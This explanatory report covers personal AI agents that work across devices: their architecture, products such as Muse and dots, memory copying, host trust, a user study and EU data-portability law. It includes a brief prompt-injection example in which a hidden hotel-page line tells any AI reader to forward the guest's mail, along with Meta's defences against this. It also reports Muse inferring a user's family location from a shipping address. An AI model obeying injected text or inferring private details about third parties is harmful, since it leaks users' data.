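# Personal AI agents that follow a user across devices: permissions, portable history and governance

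## What a personal agent is and what it carries

A personal AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act for one person on that person's accounts, files and devices. It works for weeks at a time, partly while the person is away, and remembers them from one day to the next. Large companies began offering such agents to the public in September 2026. Typical jobs include booking travel, sorting mail and watching for better prices. People use the same agent on several devices, often including a phone and a work computer. Each move between devices has practical and legal consequences, because the agent carries information about its user and the means to access their accounts, and because some of the devices belong to someone else.

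Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026) proposed a similar definition in *nanoMuse*, which describes their own open-source agent. They add that a personal agent must account to its user afterwards, with a log of what it did and a list of the permissions it holds. That requirement fits a well-made agent better than the whole category. A program that booked its owner's flights for months and kept no log would be a poor personal agent, but the airline and the owner would still have to deal with its bookings. It is therefore better to treat accountability as a quality that personal agents have to varying degrees.

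### Chatbots, voice assistants and task agents

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the everyday example of an internet bill that goes up unexpectedly. The company's personal agents, called dots, are supposed to notice the increase and look for a cheaper deal. The same example helps distinguish personal agents from similar systems.

A chatbot answers in text, so a user who asks how to lower an internet bill gets a list of options and has to act on them alone. A single product can have both chatbot and agent functions, which makes its brand name a poor guide to what it does. ChatGPT became famous as a chatbot, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it has also been able to read a user's iCloud mail and change calendar entries since 27 October, and dots are a feature of the same app.

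Voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant can do small tasks on request, like setting a timer. In their history of these assistants, Liu and colleagues characterize them as answering a question and then waiting for the next. The assistants do nothing between requests, so they don't detect, for example, that a user's bill has gone up.

A task agent completes a job with many steps and then stops. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gave the example of planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. The agent worked through websites on its own computer, asked the user to log in where necessary, and finished once it had ordered the groceries. With a task agent, the user still has to notice what needs doing and ask for it. Isa Fulford, who worked on the product, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful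 Agent Yet* that "every agent task is initiated by the user" and that in future the agent should also do things nobody had asked for.

A personal agent can take on the bill as a "standing assignment" (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*) and work on it between conversations. It differs from a task agent in degree, since a task agent with a memory and a timer can do most of the same things. The difference still matters because a task agent usually acts within minutes of the user's request, often with the user watching, while a personal agent may act on a permission given three weeks ago, in a situation the user did not have in mind at the time.

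### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained neural network that reads text, and often pictures of a screen, and writes what to do next. It is the easiest part of an agent to replace. OpenAI launched dots on its GPT-6 Astra model, and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company introduced a system in November that sends different tasks to different, cheaper models. Users of nanoMuse choose among eighteen model providers. The model doesn't have to contain anything about the user, although Liu and colleagues note that vendors train their models on users' chats unless the user opts out.

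The surrounding program turns the model's output into action. It gives the model the user's request, some of the agent's stored memory and a list of available tools. The model outputs a proposed action, such as searching the mailbox. The program runs the search and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. The program can also start a job at a set hour or when a message arrives, so the agent can work while its user is asleep. The program may run on the maker's computers (a cloud-run agent) or on the user's own phone or computer (a device-run agent). Before the program carries out any proposed action, a component called a permission gate should check it against what the user has allowed.

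The user's history, also called context, is everything the agent keeps about the person: conversations, notes, preferences and whatever it has inferred. Much of it is stored in memory files, texts that the agent loads to recall something and that the user can often open and correct. The nanoMuse phone app has one file about who the user is, another for facts that hold across conversations, and a dated diary. Meta's agent Muse apparently also keeps a file for each person and group in the user's life, but the evidence is a copy of its instructions whose origin Liu and colleagues could not verify. If the copy is genuine, much of the history concerns people who never signed up to use the agent. The history can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own agent does not record which model wrote a line or how confident it was, so a strong model may later treat a weak model's guess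 as fact.

A credential is a secret that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, a key or an access token. A service issues an access token to a program for certain actions and a limited time. A browser session that stays signed in serves much the same purpose as a credential. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes a sign-in form that OpenAI added on 25 August to the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer jobs. The user types the password, and OpenAI promises that the model never sees it and that the company does not store it. Hiding the password from the model is a real precaution, but the signed-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI and is enough to act on the account. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager.

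A grant is a permission the user has given the agent. It has a scope, which is the list of actions or data it covers, and a duration. A grant is different from a credential such as a mailbox password, which gives full access to the mailbox even when the grant allows the agent only to read it. In Muse, according to Liu and colleagues, a grant can last for a single use, a session, a task or a fixed period, or indefinitely. An approval is narrower than a grant because the user agrees to only one proposed action. Subscribers in the United States, for example, approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

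All of these parts are exposed to prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly takes text in a page, mail or file as an instruction. For example, a line hidden in a hotel's web page might tell any AI reading it to forward the guest's recent mail. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta uses training and classifiers to make Muse less likely to obey such a line, and fixed limits outside the model to restrict what Muse can do if it obeys anyway.

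### How the products arrived

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change, came first. Liu and colleagues date Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, to July 2025, and OpenClaw to November 2025. Both run on the user's own computer or server, remember the user across sessions and take messages through chat apps the user already has. Users have to set up the agent and keep it running themselves, which limits the audience to people who can.

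Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. The full title of Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) called it the first personal AI agent in the world "built for everyone". Given the two open projects, the claim to be first depends entirely on the words "built for everyone". That part has some merit, because Meta runs the computer and the user needs only an app. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) described a product that books, buys and negotiates for its user, and reported Meta's promise to keep the conversations away from advertising.

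Competitors followed within three weeks. A new company called Today released an agent of the same name on 15 September. The company Manus released Manus Cue on 28 September. It gives each agent its own e-mail address, phone number and wallet, an unusual design that lets other people correspond with the agent directly. OpenAI presented dots on 29 September, and Keverenge reports that it plans to give them e-mail addresses too. At first OpenAI offered dots on personal accounts only to adult subscribers of its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In late October it began letting some American users reach their dot by text message, with the same memory and connected apps as in ChatGPT. On 2 December it extended dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide, including the European countries it had left out.

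Muse has also spread. An 8 December article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), lists eight countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Mexico, Australia, the United Kingdom and Brazil. The list omits the European Union, where Meta announced the agent on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026).

The number of Muse users depends on how use is measured. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* used internal company data from the weeks after the launch to count more than 3 million people who gave Muse at least one prompt a week. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Zuckerberg added that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily,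 according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. These figures imply roughly 2.5 million daily users at that time.

The newest download and retention figures come from the market research firm Sensor Tower and the bank Morgan Stanley, as reported by 金融界. Muse averaged about 510,000 downloads a day over the latest 30 days, up from 260,000 in its first 30. The share of new users still using it after seven days rose from 30% on 20 September to 45% on 4 December. Morgan Stanley estimates that more than 700 million people are online in the countries where Muse is available. This is an upper limit on Muse's market, although the article's headline gives it as the number of users.

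### Lena's trip

Lena is an invented traveller whose personal agent can read and send her mail and see her calendar. It holds a payment card she saved and a note about a medical condition she once mentioned in conversation. The example is realistic. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the tasks for which OpenAI introduced dots. In remarks relayed by Сизов, Zuckerberg said that connecting mail and calendars was a popular use of Muse, and that a group of engaged users who buy through it made average purchases of more than $200.

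On Sunday evening Lena picks up her phone and asks the agent to book a week away. It finds free dates in her calendar and starts comparing flights and hotels.

On Monday morning Lena continues on her laptop, which her employer owns and administers. Existing products already allow this. OpenAI syncs ChatGPT Work conversations across web, phone and desktop if they run in its cloud, while local conversations stay on the computer where they began. Lena's agent has meanwhile found a hotel. Because of the medical note, it asks her whether the room should have a refrigerator for her medicine. That question is now on the laptop's screen and may also be in its storage.

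Lena is out of the office at noon when her agent needs her approval to pay for the hotel. The request appears on her smart glasses with a name and an amount, and she says yes. Liu and colleagues recommend this sort of arrangement, in which the agent asks on whichever device the user has at hand and shows the action as it will happen. Glasses have room for a price but much less for the cancellation terms.

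In the evening, Lena notices that her phone is missing. It is still signed in, and the agent has not yet booked her flight home. A cloud-run agent will keep working without the phone and will still have access to her card and mailbox. If the agent is device-run and was stored on the phone, her history and credentials are missing with it.

Lena agreed to give the agent her mail and calendar. Her employer, which owns the laptop, may never have heard of the agent, and the friends and colleagues who appear in her mail had no say.

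It is unclear who made the hotel booking. The hotel's website dealt with a program, perhaps running on a computer at Meta or OpenAI, that used Lena's name and card after receiving a spoken "yes" through a pair of glasses.

Lena has the laptop and the glasses, but a stranger may have the phone. If the agent runs in the cloud, its maker controls the program and can stop it, but the services behind her accounts will keep accepting the agent's credentials until those credentials expire or someone cancels them.

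## Four ways for one agent to be on several devices

An agent can seem to move between devices when only its user does. When Lena opens her laptop on Monday and finds the conversation she began on her phone, she may naturally say that her agent has moved. Companies and journalists talk this way too. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes ChatGPT Work as "designed to move between devices", although the task may stay on one computer at OpenAI while the user switches devices.

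When people say an agent moves, they could mean at least four arrangements. These differ in where the program runs and in whether the program, the user's history, the credentials and the grants move. The arrangement determines who could read Lena's medical note and how many programs could book her a hotel.

### One agent in the cloud, with several windows

Meta gives every Muse user a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software that shares hardware with others but behaves as a separate machine. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) calls this machine the "system of record", meaning it holds the authoritative copy of everything the user puts in Muse. According to Liu and colleagues, that includes files, memory, credentials and conversation. The phone apps and the website connect directly to the machine. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*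 (2026) adds that Muse works through a built-in browser that the user can see. If Lena uses Muse and switches from her phone to her laptop on Monday, everything stays on the virtual machine, and she views it from the laptop instead. Engineers call a device used this way a thin client.

In the virtual machine, the agent, its tools and Lena's working files are in a container, an isolated area with its own file system and few rights over the rest of the machine. Stored credentials and the services that check the agent's actions are outside the container, so an agent misled by a prompt injection should still be unable to open the credential store.

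Some data leaves the virtual machine even in normal use. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse sends out "limited data" for telemetry (measurements of how the system is running) and inference (the model producing its next output). The program therefore runs in one place and the model in another, and parts of Lena's history travel between them whenever the agent decides what to do.

The virtual machine may also be temporary. The unverified copy of Muse's instructions that Liu and colleagues read indicates that Meta replaces each machine about once an hour and keeps the user's home directory. If so, Lena's agent keeps changing computers without her noticing, and only the stored data carries over.

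OpenAI's dots have much the same architecture. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot works from its own cloud computer, which the user can watch at any time. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack and Teams. Riley notes that context follows the dot between these channels, so a user can hand a project begun in ChatGPT to a team in Slack without briefing the dot again. But colleagues can also see what the dot says in Slack, and the same continuity could bring details about Lena's refrigerator into a conversation at work.

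Some of these devices do more than display the agent. Liu and colleagues found that a paired phone can supply Muse with contacts, calendar entries and its location, and that the Muse app for Mac lets the agent operate other programs on the screen. According to Riley, a dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop if the owner permits it. On 2 October Meta published a kit for building small gadgets that pair with Muse over Bluetooth and can run a program or read and write a file on the agent's command. Shanklin (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Coming To Its AI Glasses* that Muse is also coming to Meta's smart glasses. In all these cases the agent's program stays in the cloud, but some of its actions take place on the device. Lena's employer might accept a browser tab that shows her travel plans but object strongly to a program at Meta that can click on things on the company's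 laptop.

The main advantage of this architecture is that there is only one agent, so two devices cannot hold conflicting records of what it has done. The main disadvantages are that one company's computers hold everything and that Lena cannot reach her agent without a connection.

### Separate agents joined by a relay

Each device that runs nanoMuse has its own agent. The Android app contains a small Linux system, a browser and a scheduler, and the desktop program is similarly complete. The iPhone version lacks only the ability to operate other apps, which Apple's system does not allow. The web version is an exception because it is an interface to a program running on one of the user's own computers.

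An agent on a single device doesn't need a server from the project. The user enters a key from a model provider, and according to Liu and colleagues, the only user data that then leaves the device is in the model calls. This is a large exception, because the calls include parts of the user's history.

Several devices need a relay to work together. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an order number from a phone entered in a spreadsheet on a Mac. The Mac's agent treats the phone as one of its tools and sends it a request through the relay. The person at the phone approves either that one request or all requests from that Mac. The phone's agent then looks up the number, subject to the phone's own permission gate, and returns it. Permissions granted on one device do not carry over to another. If Lena has let the agent on her phone read a banking app, the agent on her laptop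 can ask for the balance, but whether it gets an answer depends on the phone's rules.

The relay stores:

- the account, which consists of a hashed identifier (scrambled so that the relay can recognize it but not read it back), the keys the relay has issued and the device that received each key
- a ledger of model calls, with the model, the amount of text and the cost
- the agent's profile
- a record of which devices are present
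- the text of conversations that the user syncs, which means the main conversation by default and side conversations on request.

It never stores files, images or the output of tools, and the ledger never includes the content of a model call. A separate setting, however, keeps the text of chats with the project's community models in order to train an open model. This setting is on by default for new accounts on the relay that the project runs, but users can turn it off. Liu and colleagues write that they are less sure of this choice than of any other in the project.

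The promise about tool output also protects less than it seems to. If Lena asks what her clinic wrote, the relay does not keep the clinic's message, but the agent's reply probably repeats the important part, and that reply is part of a conversation that syncs by default.

The relay does not store memory files, so the phone agent's notes about Lena seem to reach the laptop's agent only when they come up in a synced conversation. Two devices could have the same full transcript of a conversation but save different notes from it.

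The project's relay is one program on one machine. Users who don't want to trust it can run their own for an estimated $4 to $6 a month outside mainland China, plus the cost of the model. Someone must also be willing to look after the server.

Muse has a stronger barrier between the agent and its credentials than nanoMuse does. On a single device, nanoMuse's permission gate runs in the same trust domain as the agent, and no protected store keeps the real credentials out of the agent's reach. As a result, Liu and colleagues write, "a compromise of the device is a compromise of the agent." Lena therefore has good reason not to install such an agent on her employer's laptop. A full installation would expose everything the agent keeps on that machine, rather than just what a browser window displays.

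### Memory copied into a new installation

Lena could instead install the agent on a second device and load her old memory files and settings into it. nanoMuse keeps these on the phone as ordinary text. Some files describe the user, SOUL.md describes who the agent is supposed to be, and HEARTBEAT.md lists its routines. Copying these files therefore transfers the agent's character and routines as well as its knowledge of Lena. Liu and colleagues noticed that three of Muse's files apparently have the same names as their counterparts in OpenClaw. This suggests that different developers divide up an agent's memory in similar ways, though it doesn't guarantee that either program could make good use of the other's files.

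According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. The program and its computer are new to the user, but some of the history carries over from ChatGPT.

The copy usually should not include credentials. Anyone who finds a folder containing passwords or access tokens can get into the accounts, so a careful export leaves them out and the user signs in again. Grants are easy to copy because they are lines in a settings file, but the new installation should ask for them again, since Lena did not have a company laptop in mind when she said yes on her own phone. Work in progress is hard to copy because things like a half-completed booking form in an open browser tab are not in any memory file.

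Copying also leaves the original in place, which is the main way it differs from moving. Suppose one of the routines checks fares every morning and buys a ticket if the price falls below $400. If Lena copies the routine, saves her card in both installations and forgets to switch off the original, she may get two tickets.

### A program that travels

In the 1990s some researchers and companies wanted the program itself to move between computers. General Magic, a Californian company founded in 1990, developed a language for this, Telescript. Each participating computer ran an interpreter, called an engine, that executed Telescript programs. A program could stop partway through its work and have the engine package its code and current state, such as the values of its variables and the point it had reached. The engine sent this package to an engine on another computer, where the program resumed.

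The idea suited the devices of the time. A handheld computer in 1994 had little processing power and a slow connection, often billed by the minute. Lena could have sent a small program to an airline's computer, disconnected, and collected the result later. The program would have searched the fares where they were stored, and only the answer would have come back over the phone line. Each Telescript program also carried a permit, similar to a grant that travels with the agent, which limited how long the program could run and how much of a host's resources it could use.

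Aglets, from IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, did something similar in Java. Java had no standard way to save the exact point a running program had reached, so an aglet carried its code and data with it and restarted from an agreed place in the code. Researchers called this weak mobility and Telescript's version strong mobility.

Travelling programs never became the normal way to use online services. Every airline would have had to run an engine and let strangers' programs onto its computers, and connections soon became cheap enough for people to query websites remotely. Current personal agents do the same: when Muse looks for flights, it visits the airline's website from a computer at Meta, and the airline does not run any part of Muse.

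The following table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Program | User's history | Credentials | Grants | Where the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-run agent with several windows (Muse, dots) | Stays | Stays, though each window displays parts of it | Stay with the provider | Stay with the provider | On the provider's computer |
| Device-run agents joined by a relay (nanoMuse) | Installed separately on each device | Text of synced conversations travels | Stay on each device | Stay on each device | On the device that does the job |
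| Memory copied into a new installation | Installed again | A copy travels and the original remains | Should stay behind, so the user signs in again | Should stay behind, so the user is asked again | On both devices, until the user stops one |
| Travelling program (Telescript, Aglets) | Travels | The part it carries travels | Any it carries travel | Travel as limits attached to the program | On each host in turn |

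A product can combine these approaches. For example, if Meta does replace its virtual machines every hour, Muse loads its saved state into a new machine each time, while the user keeps seeing the same window.

### The malicious host

A computer has to read a program's instructions and data to run it, and it can alter whatever it reads. Mobile-agent researchers called this the malicious-host problem. If Lena's travelling program has a spending limit of $900 and arrives at a second airline's computer with a $640 quote from the first, that computer can read both figures. It can delete the quote and ask for $890, and it can copy her card number. It can also run the program fifty times with different prices, note the highest one the program accepts, and then let a fresh copy proceed as if this were its first visit.

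Protecting a host from a malicious visiting program is easier than protecting the program from a malicious host, because the host's interpreter can refuse any instruction that would read private files or use too much memory. The program has no comparable power over the machine that runs it.

Researchers found partial defences. Each airline could sign its quote, so that the next airline could still read it but could not change it without detection. The program could travel without a payment card and bring the offers back for Lena to choose from, but then it could not buy a cheap seat on the spot. Cryptographers have also developed ways to compute on encrypted data that the host cannot read, but these are far slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious obstacle for large AI models.

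The problem takes a different form with today's agents. Lena's cloud-run agent has one main host, which is also its maker, whereas a travelling program might have visited a dozen hosts run by strangers. Lena can find out who her agent's host is and hold it to its promises, which is an improvement, but the host now has months of her history instead of the details of one errand. SiliconANGLE describes Meta as trying to convince people that it won't snoop on their data, then explains Sentinel, the component that checks everything leaving the virtual machine. Sentinel restrains the agent, but it can't protect Lena from Meta, which wrote it and owns the machine it runs on. Device-run agents have hosts too, and on a work laptop the employer is in the position of the second airline.

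Hardware makers offer a better solution, called confidential computing. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the data centre's operator should see only scrambled data. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. Lena's phone could compare this fingerprint with the expected one and release the key to her history only if they match. Meta (2026) promised at Muse's launch to introduce such a machine, Muse Confidential VM, later that year. Meta says it will encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot access it.

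If it works as promised, this would solve a large part of the problem, particularly for stored history. Several difficulties would remain:

- The agent has to work while Lena is asleep, so some usable form of her key must be present inside the running machine. During that time she depends on the chip to guard it.
- Lena has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, in some cases with physical access to the hardware, which a data centre's owner always has.
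- A fingerprint identifies the software without showing that it is harmless. With new versions every hour, someone independent would have to inspect each one, or Lena's phone would have to accept whatever Meta publishes.
- Muse's model receives data from outside the virtual machine. Meta's announcement does not mention the computers that run the model, and they would need similar protection.

Confidential computing also doesn't protect against prompt injection, since a deceived agent will leak data from an encrypted machine as readily as from an ordinary one. The host can still switch the machine off. Lena could trust the operator much less, but she would have to trust the chipmaker and whoever checks the software. That seems a good trade if someone actually does the check.

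### When two copies are the same agent

Lena could have the same agent on two devices even if they use different models. Some products already switch between models, and few users would say that they get a new agent each time. Changing the model can matter in practice, because another model may interpret the same notes differently, but it is more like altering the agent than replacing it.

The user's history is a better candidate. Lena probably thinks of her agent as the one that knows about her trip and her medicine. If Meta replaces its machines hourly, saved data also connects this morning's Muse with this afternoon's. But history can be copied, and two programs with the same history can then do different things.

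Grants matter most to the services behind Lena's accounts, which must decide what a program may do. But grants are a poor test of an agent's identity, because Lena can withdraw one without replacing her agent.

The remaining criterion, having the same responsible provider (the company Lena would complain to), is not enough either. According to OpenAI's help page, subscribers can have a dot in their personal workspace, and members of a company's Enterprise workspace can create one there. Lena could therefore have two dots from the same provider, running on the same models, with her employer's administrator controlling one of them. She would hardly want them to count as the same agent.

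Even all four criteria together can fail. Suppose Lena's agent is device-run, and on Sunday night she copies it from her phone to her own laptop. She gives both copies the same grants, including permission to book hotels for up to $500 without asking. On Monday morning she is on a train and the laptop has no connection. She tells its agent, which runs a small model locally, that she can't leave until Thursday and that it must now ask before spending more than $300. The phone in her bag is online, but its agent still has Wednesday as her departure date and books a room for $450. The laptop's agent has prepared a $280 booking from Thursday, which it will send as soon as it is online.

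The two copies had the same history, model, grants and provider on Sunday, but by Monday noon they are about to leave Lena with two hotel bookings. The offline copy could not book anything on the train, but it could book a second hotel when it reconnects if it acts before finding out what the other copy did.

Some of the differences are easy to reconcile. The departure date should follow Lena's latest instruction, as long as both copies recorded when they received their instructions. Liu and colleagues propose that a line the person wrote should outrank any line a model wrote, and that an agent should recheck an old line when a new question overlaps with it. The first rule would not help here, because both dates came from Lena, and nanoMuse does not have the second yet. It is safer to apply the stricter spending limit until she confirms which she wants. The phone's booking is harder because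 merging files will not undo it, so Lena has to cancel it on the hotel's terms.

The copies lack a single up-to-date record that each must consult before acting. Muse has one in its virtual machine. A pair of device-run agents can approximate it if only one device has the right to pay and the other may prepare bookings but not send them, although nobody can then pay through the agent if the first device is lost or out of battery. Consulting a shared record still seems the most useful test of whether Lena has one agent. The copies can be treated as one while they do this, but once they stop, she has two agents with the same name and the same card, however alike they are. The hotels see only one customer, and whether she owes both of them depends on contract law.

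### How users react when an assistant changes bodies

Users can't see where a program runs, so they have to judge from other cues whether it is the same agent. *Migratable AI* (Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues, 2020) tested two such cues with 72 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant pretended to be on the way to a job interview and talked for about two minutes with each of three devices: an Alexa speaker as the assistant at home, a mobile robot as the receptionist, and a smart television as a companion in the waiting room.

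The experiment varied whether information moved between the devices and whether identity did. When information moved, the robot already had the participant's name, reason for coming and feelings about the interview, and the television had the participant's choice of drink. Otherwise the devices asked again. When identity moved, all three devices had the same voice and the same round, panda-like face. Each of the four combinations had 18 participants.

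Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires, which the researchers converted to scores with a maximum of 1. Participants also played a game with each device. They had four tokens, each worth $1 if they kept it and $2 to the other player if they gave it away. The trust score from the game was the number of tokens a participant gave plus the number they expected to receive, divided by the maximum of eight.

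| Measure | Information moved | Information did not move | p | Identity moved | Identity did not move | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (questionnaire) | .668 | .611 | .018 | .666 | .613 | .028 |
| Trust (game) | .497 | .329 | .0003 | .459 | .369 | .065 |
| Competence | .721 | .647 | .016 | .719 | .649 | .023 |
| Likeability | .777 | .710 | .027 | .770 | .717 | .081 |
| Social presence | .582 | .563 | .506 | .613 | .530 | .002 |

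The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if moving the information or identity had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat a value below .05 as significant. The largest effect was in the game, where participants gave and expected about four of the eight tokens when the devices shared information and about 2.6 when they did not. The effects of identity were less consistent. In their discussion, Tejwani and colleagues list likeability among the significant effects of a shared identity, but the p-value they report for it is .081, which is above .05.

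Participants who got both a shared memory and a shared identity reported significantly more trust than each of the other three groups, which, judging by the averages, scored about the same as one another. Most of the apparent benefit of moving either information or identity therefore seems to come from the eighteen people who got both.

Remarks from the participants suggest a reason. Some felt exposed when a new face already knew about them. One said the devices "seemed to share all of the information about me", and another stopped trusting Alexa after learning that the receptionist knew what Alexa had heard. In the group that met a familiar face with no memory, one participant said it did not feel as if "my agent" was there.

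The study was small and the conversations were short. The participants averaged 24 years old, and none had given the assistant access to a mailbox or a credit card. A companion paper on users' emotions, also called *Migratable AI* (2020), lists groups of the same sizes and ages, so it probably draws on the same people and should not count as a second confirmation.

The assistant in Tejwani and colleagues' system also ran on a cloud server instead of moving between the bodies. The server interpreted what people said and told each device which face, voice and facts to use. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Migratable AI*, nevertheless describes an agent that can "disembody itself" and enter another device. The three bodies were windows onto the assistant, as Lena's phone and laptop are for Muse, and participants' trust depended on what appeared in them. A dishonest program could also display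 a familiar face and a few remembered facts.

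## The user's history: taking it along and keeping it in its place

After her trip, Lena may want to switch to another company's agent. The new agent will know nothing about her unless she can bring her history, and she will want the new company to use that history only where it belongs. What she can take depends largely on how each line got into her memory file. Suppose it contains these three:

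- "Takes a medicine that has to be kept cold." Lena provided this herself in a conversation.
- "Compared hotels on four evenings, always after 10 p.m." The agent observed this while she was using it.
- "Will probably pay more when she books late at night." The agent inferred this from her searches and purchases.

*Data Portability in a Data-Driven World* traces this classification to a 2014 roundtable of privacy experts at the OECD. The paper treats provided and observed data as raw data and the rest as generated data, which includes inferences and derived data, such as the average price Lena pays for a room.

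An agent can infer things about people other than the user. According to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026), Muse used an Amazon shipping address to work out where a user's family was.

An agent's notes often mix what the user said with the model's interpretation, and the distinction matters in law. For example, if Lena says she can't face another early flight, the model may save "prefers afternoon departures".

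### What Article 20 covers

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the main European right to take their data elsewhere. They can receive it in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it to another controller, an organization that decides why and how to use personal data. For a cloud-run agent, the controller is normally the agent's maker.

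The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body on data protection, gave the standard interpretation in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines, according to the EDPB's page *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679, WP242 rev.01*. They predate personal agents by years, so applying them to Lena's memory file takes some interpretation.

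The data must concern Lena. Her mail and calendar also concern other people, but the Article 29 Working Party advised companies not to read this condition too narrowly. For instance, a telephone subscriber should receive their call records even though the records also identify the other people on the calls. Lena's correspondence should therefore qualify.

The right is also limited to data that Lena provided. The Working Party counted observed data as provided, including search history, location and the heartbeat recorded by a wearable device, so the right covers Lena's medicine and her evening searches. The Working Party excluded whatever the company creates by analysing such data, including credit scores, user profiles and the results of personalization. The right therefore does not cover the guess about what Lena will pay at night, and "prefers afternoon departures" could count as either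 provided or created data. Her original message about early flights is clearly covered, so it is safest to request the conversations as well as the notes.

One argument for leaving out inferences, made in *Data Portability in a Data-Driven World*, is that their added value comes from the firms that pay to produce them. That seems fair for a bank's credit-scoring system. The argument is weaker for a personal agent, whose user may pay for a subscription precisely so that it will learn about her, and a single line in a memory file reveals little about how the model works. Leaving out inferences also harms users less than it did in 2016, because a new agent can reread the exported conversations and draw its own conclusions, unless the old company has already deleted the raw data.

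Lena can still see the inference because, as the Working Party pointed out, the separate right of access in Article 15 applies to data outside the portability right. She can read the line about late bookings, decide whether it is true, and type it into the new agent if she wants. She would then have provided it to the new company, so she could probably take it along the next time she switched.

Article 20 applies only if the company uses the data on the basis of consent or a contract with the person. Most of what a personal agent does for a subscriber should qualify. Records that the law requires a company to keep, for example to detect money laundering, do not qualify. It is harder to say whether Article 20 covers an agent in an employer's workspace, because the Working Party doubted that employees can usually consent freely and recommended judging such cases individually.

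The processing must also be automated, as an agent's always is, and must not be necessary for a public task, a condition that rarely excludes commercial agents.

Finally, the transfer must not harm the rights of others. Lena can take her friends' messages, but the new provider must leave the messages under her control and use them only for her personal purposes. It must not use them to advertise to her friends or add to its existing profiles of them. The Working Party specifically warned social networks about this, and the warning is relevant to Meta, which runs both Muse and Facebook.

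A company has one month to respond, or three in complex cases, and normally cannot charge. If it refuses, it must still reply and give its reasons. Exporting the data doesn't delete them, so Lena has to request erasure separately. The new company does not have to accept the data, and if it accepts them, it should keep only what its service needs.

Article 20 is weakest on direct transfers between companies, which the old provider must make only "where technically feasible". The Data Transfer Initiative's *The DMA-GDPR joint guidelines* (2025) criticizes regulators for still not explaining what this means. Companies have no duty to make their systems compatible, so Lena may receive a large archive that her new agent can open but not use well.

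Fieldfisher's *Right to data portability* shows that British users have the same right. It became relevant to Muse when, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026), the agent launched there on 24 November. If Lena's agent runs on her device and keeps its memory in ordinary text files, she can copy them without asking anyone.

### Gatekeepers and American states

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives users in the European Union a stronger right, but only against the seven very large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Their duties apply to particular services, called core platform services. There are 23 of these, according to a Commission report published by the Council of the EU.

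Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to give users, and companies they authorize, free, continuous and real-time access to data the users have provided or generated on the platform. The European Commission gives the example of Google Search history, which another business can fetch through an API at any time with the user's permission. Each authorization lasts up to 180 days.

Law firms describe the DMA right as broader than Article 20. Baker Botts mentions observed data, data stored on the device and real-time access. The Working Party had already included observed data under Article 20. Real-time access is the bigger change, because it gives Lena a continuous feed instead of a single copy. The European Commission and EDPB (2025) published draft guidelines on how the two rights interact. Taylor Wessing reads them as extending the DMA right to other people's data, such as information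 about chat partners, if the user's activity generated it.

Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, objected that indefinite real-time access to large datasets could "significantly increase the attack surface for data breaches" and proposed periodic transfers or time-limited access. The objection is reasonable, although Bitkom represents companies that would have to build these systems. Google's 180-day limit partly addresses it, but half a year is a long time for a forgotten permission to stay active.

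It is less clear whether the DMA covers what a personal agent remembers. Some commentators cited in Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* think OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to become gatekeepers, because generative AI is not on the list of core platform services. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, adds that an AI service could still qualify if it fits an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants. The commentators cited by Hausfeld argue that chatbots are not virtual assistants because their main purpose is to generate answers, not to give access to other services or control connected devices. This argument is much weaker for dots or Muse, because an agent that books hotels and operates gadgets gives access to other services almost by definition.

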